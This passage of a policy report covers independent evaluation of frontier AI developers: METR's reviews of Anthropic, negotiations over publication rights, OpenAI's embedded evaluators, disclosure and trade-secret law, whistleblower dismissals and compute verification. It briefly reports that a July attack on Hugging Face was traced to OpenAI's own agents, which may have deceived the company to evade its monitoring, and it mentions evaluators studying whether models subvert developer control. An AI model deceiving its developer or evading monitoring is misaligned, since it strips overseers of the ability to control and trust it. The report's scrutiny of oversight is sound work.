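The undisclosed estimate supported Anthropic's case in 2025, and METR accepted it. In 2026, METR reported that private facts about scale and training weakened Anthropic's case. METR reported both findings, which is some evidence of its independence. But readers could not connect its judgement in either year to a specific amount of compute, which Anthropic treats as commercially sensitive.

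METR had some ways to check what Anthropic told it. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the version METR tested could perform about as well as the model did internally. It also asked that Anthropic's employees be able to see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object, and it sought interviews with staff who hadn't read them. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee and found no substantial inconsistencies. It wasn't able to publish Anthropic's answers.

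Even so, METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first answered that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

Such revisions help readers, but they can also hide how weak the first draft was. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. In the March 2026 review, METR addressed this by listing the objections it had dropped after Anthropic revised its report. For its May review of another Anthropic report, METR published both the original and the updated text.

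The May review also shows that counting redactions measures secrecy poorly. According to METR's updated version, Anthropic's chapter on automated research contained no redactions for METR to comment on. But the chapter relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR saw some of this evidence through other work with the company, and again didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published it.

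### Bargaining over publication rights

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, both leading companies promised evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

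Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private negotiations. As late as 5 October, they were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. Reuters had also seen a contract that allowed a developer to bar evaluators from publishing its confidential information without consent. Such clauses are common in other industries, but in AI a fact that would help a rival, such as how a company trains its models, may also be what an evaluator needs to explain a risk.

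Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

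These answers leave room for informal influence, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they had drafted, edited and redacted the report partly with the aim of not deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

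This admission matters more than most contract terms. An evaluator with full editorial control may still soften its wording if it hopes to return.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic set out three levels of access, which Reuters describes.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
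| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. Compared with the March review, METR gained access and a firmer right to publish. A day earlier, METR had asked Anthropic and other developers for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits and redactions.

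UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* also reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's six people as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Such sharing may be more useful than a list of documents, because an outsider often doesn't know which document to ask for.

Accounts differ on whether METR is barred from seeing customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, or only from publishing them. Reuters describes them as off limits, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists them among the things Anthropic can redact, though it includes only "certain" architecture details. If METR can read the material but not publish it, it can still take it into account in its conclusions.

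SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in a weaker position because it needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review. Starting with limited rights gives Anthropic time to learn whether an evaluator handles secrets carefully, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to avoid annoying the company during its first review.

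### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with four organisations, each with a different task and different limits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints.

| Evaluator | Subject | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
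| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal; terms for monitoring not final |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |

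Apollo Research has published the most about its terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. They plan two reports, one on training and one on testing, internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect subversion.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects the conclusion and readers' ability to assess it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) notes that outsiders may still find it hard to check how the evaluators reached their conclusions.

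The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo Research may interview. Apollo Research can't publish information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safeguard was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo Research can't find evidence of it in the logs, Apollo Research can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account from the public.

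Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee can't speak to them in confidence. Employees may well hesitate to make contact, since two people OpenAI dismissed believe their contact with outside evaluators was the reason, which the company disputes.

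Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

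Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to invite them voluntarily. He also thinks the company is backing away from Altman's pledge. He says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, but mentions a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that it isn't acting for money alone.

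No findings under the four agreements seem to have appeared yet. If Apollo Research's four months began with the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027. METR published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. In its assessment of research acceleration, also from early November, METR could tell readers how much Anthropic had redacted.

### Too few evaluators

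The most practical objection is that the evaluation team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while designing its own tests. By Anthropic's count, about 30,000 agents do research and engineering for the company at any given time, or 5,000 for every METR employee inside it.

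Evaluators can give some of the reading to AI agents, but their work can be unreliable. In the Hugging Face investigation, evaluators had to use agents on a large scale. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

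A small team can still learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose one in every 1,000 agent transcripts contains serious misbehaviour. An evaluator who reads 500 transcripts chosen at random has a chance of finding at least one bad case of

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

If one transcript in a thousand shows misbehaviour, reading about 3,000 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The number needed is almost the same whether the company holds a hundred thousand transcripts or a hundred million. This works only if the evaluators draw the sample themselves from complete records and can recognise misbehaviour. They will still miss a problem that happened once, in a training run they didn't sample. Six evaluators with complete logs may therefore find more problems than sixty who have to ask for each file.

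### Evaluators chosen by the company

A company that selects its own evaluators can pick lenient ones. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly picked organisations with good reputations, and METR's reviews contain plenty of criticism. But a reputation built on past reviews offers less protection when an honest finding might stop a product launch or delay a share sale. The company could also keep a respected evaluator and narrow its task. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

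Withholding the evidence makes either problem harder to notice. If a lenient evaluator misses a flaw, outsiders can't find the mistake by checking the data. Letting a second evaluator see the same material and report separately would be a partial remedy. Whether to publish the evidence itself depends on what rivals and hostile governments could do with it.

METR said in March that the redactions had hardly affected its view, and in November that the redactions covered most of the best evidence. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the March conclusion, even though both conclusions came from METR and concerned the same company.

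Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison works against the company, since large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and procedures developed over decades. Bank examiners also work for public agencies, and a bank can't choose them, negotiate their access or send them away. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and did much of the negotiating over access themselves. The White House accord that both companies signed in September calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

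METR has more freedom to publish than American bank examiners, who generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential because publishing them could start a run. But examiners can order a bank to fix the problems they find. METR has no such power over Anthropic, so it depends on readers, investors and officials to act on conclusions whose evidence they may never see.

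## Disclosure laws, trade-secret exemptions and whistleblowers

AI developers can refuse to work with an evaluator, but they are legally required to comply with disclosure laws. Since 2023, the US federal government, the European Union and three American states have adopted rules that require frontier developers to hand over information. Most of these rules let companies withhold trade secrets, at least from the public, so what they must disclose depends a good deal on what the law counts as a trade secret.

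### What counts as a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The EU's trade-secrets directive, from the same year, sets nearly the same test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

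Unlike a patent, a trade secret requires no application or examiner, so a company can call a figure a trade secret and may not have to defend the claim unless the matter reaches a court.

Training compute probably qualifies as a trade secret for only some models. Anyone can work out the total for Llama 3.1 405B from numbers Meta published, so that total isn't secret. For a closed model, outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and the exact number might help a rival judge how efficient the developer is, though it is arguable whether that help is worth enough to count as economic value. Even if the figure is a trade secret, outsiders can legally estimate it from satellite images or chip sales, because both laws allow people to discover a secret independently.

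### Why telling a regulator differs from publishing

A trade secret keeps its legal protection when it is shared, as long as each recipient has a duty to keep it confidential. A cloud company that knows how many chips a customer used is normally bound by contract, and a regulator can be bound by statute. American officials who reveal trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, and the federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from release. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect confidential business information and to ask only for data they strictly need. A published figure loses trade-secret protection because every competitor can read it, and a court cannot undo the disclosure.

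In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered what the government owes a company when it publishes the company's secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing data submitted while the law promised confidentiality could amount to taking the company's property, for which the government would have to pay. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after Congress changed the law to permit disclosure, because it knew the terms and chose to seek approval anyway. A legislature therefore has more freedom to require disclosure if it announces the requirement before companies hand over the data.

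### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest to giving the federal government a register of large training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, the security around it, who held the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

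Owners of large computing clusters had to report separately. They had to give the location and total computing power of any cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15, is exactly that size:

100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP/s

A cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Officials could have compared reports of large clusters with developers' reports of training runs, and asked what a cluster was being used for if no developer had reported a run there.

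The reports required under the order went only to the government, so the public could not read them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives officials more information than any American law now in force. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Article 53 and Annex XI require the developer to document the model's design, training process, data, compute, training time and energy use. The developer must provide this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request.

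Under Annex XII of the EU AI Act, businesses that build on a general-purpose AI model are entitled to a shorter document than the one regulators can request, and it leaves out compute. The public gets a summary of the training data, and Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Being on that list would usually mean that a model's training compute had exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations, but the list would not show by how much.

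Developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report on each systemic-risk model, but they have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. They can remove sensitive passages from it.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer. The Act doesn't require the Commission to announce its requests, so outsiders may not learn of them.

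### California, New York and Illinois

*California SB 53* (2025), which became the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. When they release such a model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses and restrictions. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day be dangerous too, and might need another law.

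Companies may redact these documents only as far as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it. SB 53 requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years but does not require them to send it to the state, so officials ordinarily read the same redacted version as the public.

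Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every quarter, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. A company can comply without disclosing how many AI agents it runs or what share of its research they do.

Incident reports are confidential as well. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or less if someone's life is in danger, and that the state may pass the report to legislators, the governor or the federal government. The definition of an incident is narrow. Mayer Brown (2025) lists four kinds, and loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

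The attack on Hugging Face in July doesn't seem to have hurt anyone, so it probably wouldn't have qualified as a loss of control. OpenAI might still have had to report it if its agents deceived the company to get around its monitoring, in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The report would then have been due on 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and only officials would have seen it.

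New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follow the Californian model. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois goes furthest in checking companies' claims, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is the first state to require independent safety audits. The audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). According to the bill summary on BillTrack50, Illinois also amended its Freedom of Information Act so that the public cannot obtain certain information from the scheme, and large developers will have to file disclosure statements and pay fees.

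| Rule | What officials receive | What the public receives | What may be withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Plans for runs above 10^26, test results, location and power of large clusters | Nothing required | No public document to redact |
| EU AI Act | Notice of crossing 10^25; compute, data and design on request | Training-data summary; list of systemic-risk models | Trade secrets, from the public |
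| California SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Safety framework; release reports | Trade secrets and security details, with reasons |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports; registration | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Incident reports; disclosure statements | Much as in California | Much as in California |

### What the public can learn about training compute

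None of these rules requires a developer to publish a model's training compute. Of those in force, only the AI Act clearly entitles a regulator to the figure.

A company that files as a frontier developer under the American thresholds indirectly discloses that it has trained, or started to train, at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. The filing doesn't show which model. Developers also publish system cards for models below the threshold, so the existence of a card doesn't show whether a model exceeded it. Anthropic's chief architect says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which outsiders can't check. If that is right, SB 53 didn't require release reports for most of them.

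Summaries of training data look more promising, since the formula 6ND needs only the number of parameters and the number of tokens. But the Commission's template lets developers give the amount of text as a broad range, and the top range is simply "more than 10 trillion tokens". For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that gives

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

as a minimum, with no maximum. The reader still can't tell whether the model crossed the EU's threshold.

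### Training-data summaries in practice

Blankvoort and colleagues had found no EU summaries from leading developers by March 2026. They suspect that the companies were exploiting the year between August 2025, when the duty began, and the start of enforcement. Some of the companies had published a paragraph or two about their data in other documents, but these fell far short of the template. Among the summaries from other developers, only the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed, and the one for Apertus, a model from the much smaller Swiss AI initiative, received the best marks.

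No later summary from a leading developer has appeared in coverage since then, though this is weaker evidence than a fresh search would be. Developers are also not yet required to publish summaries for older models, because the Act gives them until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

Since 1 January 2026, California's training-data law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve subjects, such as where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls early compliance broad and vague. OpenAI's statement lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, but an author couldn't tell from it whether OpenAI had used her book.

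xAI sued to stop the law. It argues that AB 2013 forces it to give up trade secrets, in breach of the Fifth Amendment's protection of property, and to speak against its will, in breach of the First. A federal court in California ruled against the company in March 2026, and as of late October xAI was appealing.

The *Monsanto* decision helps explain the property claim, since AB 2013 requires publication, and publishing a trade secret destroys it. But if a statement as general as OpenAI's satisfies the law, the law poses little threat to trade secrets and gives the public little information. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful, but it would also make xAI's objection more serious.

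Orr also objects to laws of this kind because even a full list of sources wouldn't explain why a developer chose them, how its web crawlers decide which pages to collect, or who judged the results good enough. Developers make many of these decisions as they go and write them up afterwards as an orderly process. The missing explanations matter to anyone who wants to contest a decision about data, but a token count would be enough for estimating compute.

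The size of the penalties may affect compliance more than the wording of the duties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter. Under the AI Act, a fine of 3% of turnover would be about $1 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

### The case against detailed publication

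The companies' competitive argument grows stronger with each figure that a law would make them publish alongside a compute total. Suppose a developer has announced that a model took 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and then publishes the chip-hours too, 216 million on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed those chips would have performed 7.8 × 10^26 operations, so

(3.1 × 10^26) ÷ (7.8 × 10^26) ≈ 40%

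and rivals now know the developer's utilisation, which depends on engineering it may have spent years on. Each further figure, such as the number of tokens or the length of the run, can expose something else when read with the rest. EU law recognises the problem, since the trade-secrets directive protects a particular combination of facts even when people in the field know each fact separately.

A law could avoid much of the conflict with trade secrecy by requiring less disclosure. A single compute total, rounded to the nearest power of ten and published a year after a model's release, would reveal little to competitors. But it would be too coarse to settle cases near a threshold, where the public most needs the figure, so officials would need the exact total.

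*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) builds on that difference between readers, starting from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised to be open about how they assess risk, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more detail with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

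Belfield proposes that companies share details of a large training run before it begins, including its start and end dates, the expected compute, a description of the data, the expected capabilities, and the location and power of the cluster. He also wants companies to say who will test the model and how much time the testers will get. In his examples, the level of detail depends on the audience. A company could tell the public that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government exactly which level of protection it has reached.

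Officials could also check the figures against each other. A company might report that it expects a run to use 10^26 FLOP, but list chips that, at 40% utilisation, would perform three times as many operations in the planned time. Officials could then ask about the difference, which might have a good explanation, such as other work sharing the cluster.

Belfield says the burden would be small because companies already have all this information. That seems right for dates, chips and planned compute. Expected capabilities are harder to report accurately, since OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 were mostly accurate but wrong on some tasks. He takes the commercial objections seriously, and for most items he concludes that costs and benefits must be weighed without saying which are greater.

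Choosing when to disclose could settle some of those cases. The expected compute and end date are most valuable to rivals before training, when rivals could change their own launch plans in response. They are also most useful then to officials and evaluators, who can still prepare. After release, rivals gain less from the same figures, and researchers can compare them with what the model does. This favours a confidential report before training and a rounded public figure later. The AI Act partly provides for the confidential report through its two-week notice, but none of the laws provides for the public figure.

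### What staff may reveal

Officials can only check the figures they have, and a company's staff are often the first to know that something is missing from a report. Most have signed non-disclosure agreements, which can protect a training method or a customer list but can't lawfully stop an employee from reporting a crime to the authorities. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

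OpenAI's exit agreements restricted more than the disclosure of secrets. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, said he had expected to give up equity worth most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them. A promise not to criticise covers even opinions based entirely on public facts, so a company doesn't need one to protect its trade secrets.

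SB 53 added protection for some employees of frontier developers who report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager with power over them or power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. If a court finds that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who made a report each month what they have done about it.

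The Act's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre engineer who sees a problem by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but may not help if the conduct is dangerous but legal. Illinois's law also requires internal reporting procedures and protects staff from retaliation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the internal reporting duties among the law's distinguishing features.

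Under these rules, an employee's protection for disclosing a fact depends on whom she tells. Suppose an engineer on a safety team knows that a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that her employer, a large developer, has published no safety framework. She can tell the attorney general, because the missing framework may violate SB 53. If she gives the training figure to a journalist, the Act doesn't protect her, and her employer could dismiss her or sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

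Journalists and researchers may still benefit indirectly. Transformer argued in 2025 that whistleblower protection makes deception more likely to be exposed, which makes companies' public statements more credible.

### OpenAI's dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the company had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

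Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. By his account, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but wouldn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He suspects OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

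The other two describe different conversations. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI told Balesni he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company thought he had leaked intellectual property, and he denies doing so. Wang says the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

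OpenAI says its investigation confirmed that all three dismissed employees mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It also says that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. According to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, a research executive told staff in a memo on 7 October that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

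A day later the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals were chilling OpenAI's open culture, and urged the company to keep its promise to host independent auditors. According to Scripps News, they also wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI hasn't published the evidence behind its account, and the researchers can't prove from outside what the company's motives were. The two accounts could both be partly true, since Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR and he may still have told METR something that OpenAI hadn't cleared. A company also has a real interest in enforcing its rules, because evaluators will get less access if staff share information with them without approval. But OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, and employees can't easily follow a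 rule they can't see in writing.

Whether the whistleblower laws would help the three depends on which version of the facts is true. METR is neither a government body nor a manager at OpenAI, so SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to it. Korbak's warnings to his managers might be protected if he had reasonable cause to think unmonitored agents posed a specific and substantial danger. He would then have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal.

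OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired* reports his claims that he had warned board members about the company's poor security, and that the document he shared was a brainstorming paper he had first checked for sensitive content. He said he hadn't thought its planning horizon was confidential, since Altman mentioned such things in public. OpenAI said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. In both cases, the staff and the company disagreed about what was confidential, and the company decided.

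### Congress and the state laws

Federal law offers little protection specifically for AI employees who report dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report serious dangers from AI even when nobody has broken a law, and would stop companies from using employment agreements to waive those rights. Companies also have no broad federal duty to disclose such dangers. In September 2026 CNA reported that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless the behaviour triggers another duty, such as those on data breaches or on events material to investors.

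Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have tried to fill that gap. Their first version, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, included whistleblower protection (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). It also included a three-year freeze on state AI laws. In a letter opposing the freeze, 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court.

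The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a narrower bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and would tighten several of the state's rules. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, including a loss of control that hurt nobody. On that timetable, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by 23 July. Continuing violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

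The bill also treats redactions more strictly than California does. A developer that removes a passage from a published document would have to send the full text to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill is confusing on audit reports, because one clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy and another seems to require an unredacted one. Neither the public release report nor the registration form includes training compute.

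Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no whistleblower protections in the July bill, such as a ban on retaliation by employers. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary.

Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Whistleblower rules aren't among the three subjects, so the staff protections in California's SB 53 might survive, though a court might have to decide.

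On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text wasn't public as of late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

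The executive branch has also tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and cut some broadband funding for states with "onerous" AI rules. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat some state laws as pre-empted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

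White House pressure can help stop a state AI bill without a court ruling. A Utah bill would have required safety plans and incident reports, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then failed in the state senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it.

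*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate held on 1 December. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, said companies need one standard across all 50 states and that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. EPIC's Alan Butler replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Schruers's point about small businesses applies less to frontier laws, which cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The three state laws also closely resemble each other.

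Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. The July version of the pre-emption clause would probably have barred states from requiring developers to publish their training FLOP, because that would be a new transparency obligation. The other version, a federal floor, could allow it if whoever applies the test agrees that publishing the number is "more protective" than keeping it secret.

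## Verifying compute use without revealing trade secrets

Even if a law made developers publish their training compute, officials would still have to trust the numbers. The EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary testing scheme all rely on companies' own reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the three jurisdictions had an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total was accurate or that a developer had reported every training run.

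An official could verify a developer's claim about its compute use by reading its code, data and logs, but these contain most of what the developer wants to keep from rivals. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to check such claims without exposing this material.

### The prover and the verifier

Computer scientists call the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. Here the prover is a developer, or a government answering for its companies. The verifier might be a regulator, a foreign government or an international agency. A typical claim is that none of a developer's training runs used more than 10^26 FLOP, which the developer has to show without handing over its code, data or model weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that the prover would break the rule if it could still appear to comply. The verifier can, however,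 treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as auditors do.

To prove that it made no undeclared runs above the limit, a developer has to account for all of its chips. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If its owner declares three runs of 6 × 10^25 operations each, those account for 1.8 × 10^26. The verifier still has to find out whether the other 1.3 × 10^26 went to an undeclared run, because that is enough to exceed the limit.

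Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divide the task into four checks:

- The declared work was what the developer said it was.
- The declared work complied with the rule.
- The known data centres did nothing else.
- There are no hidden data centres.

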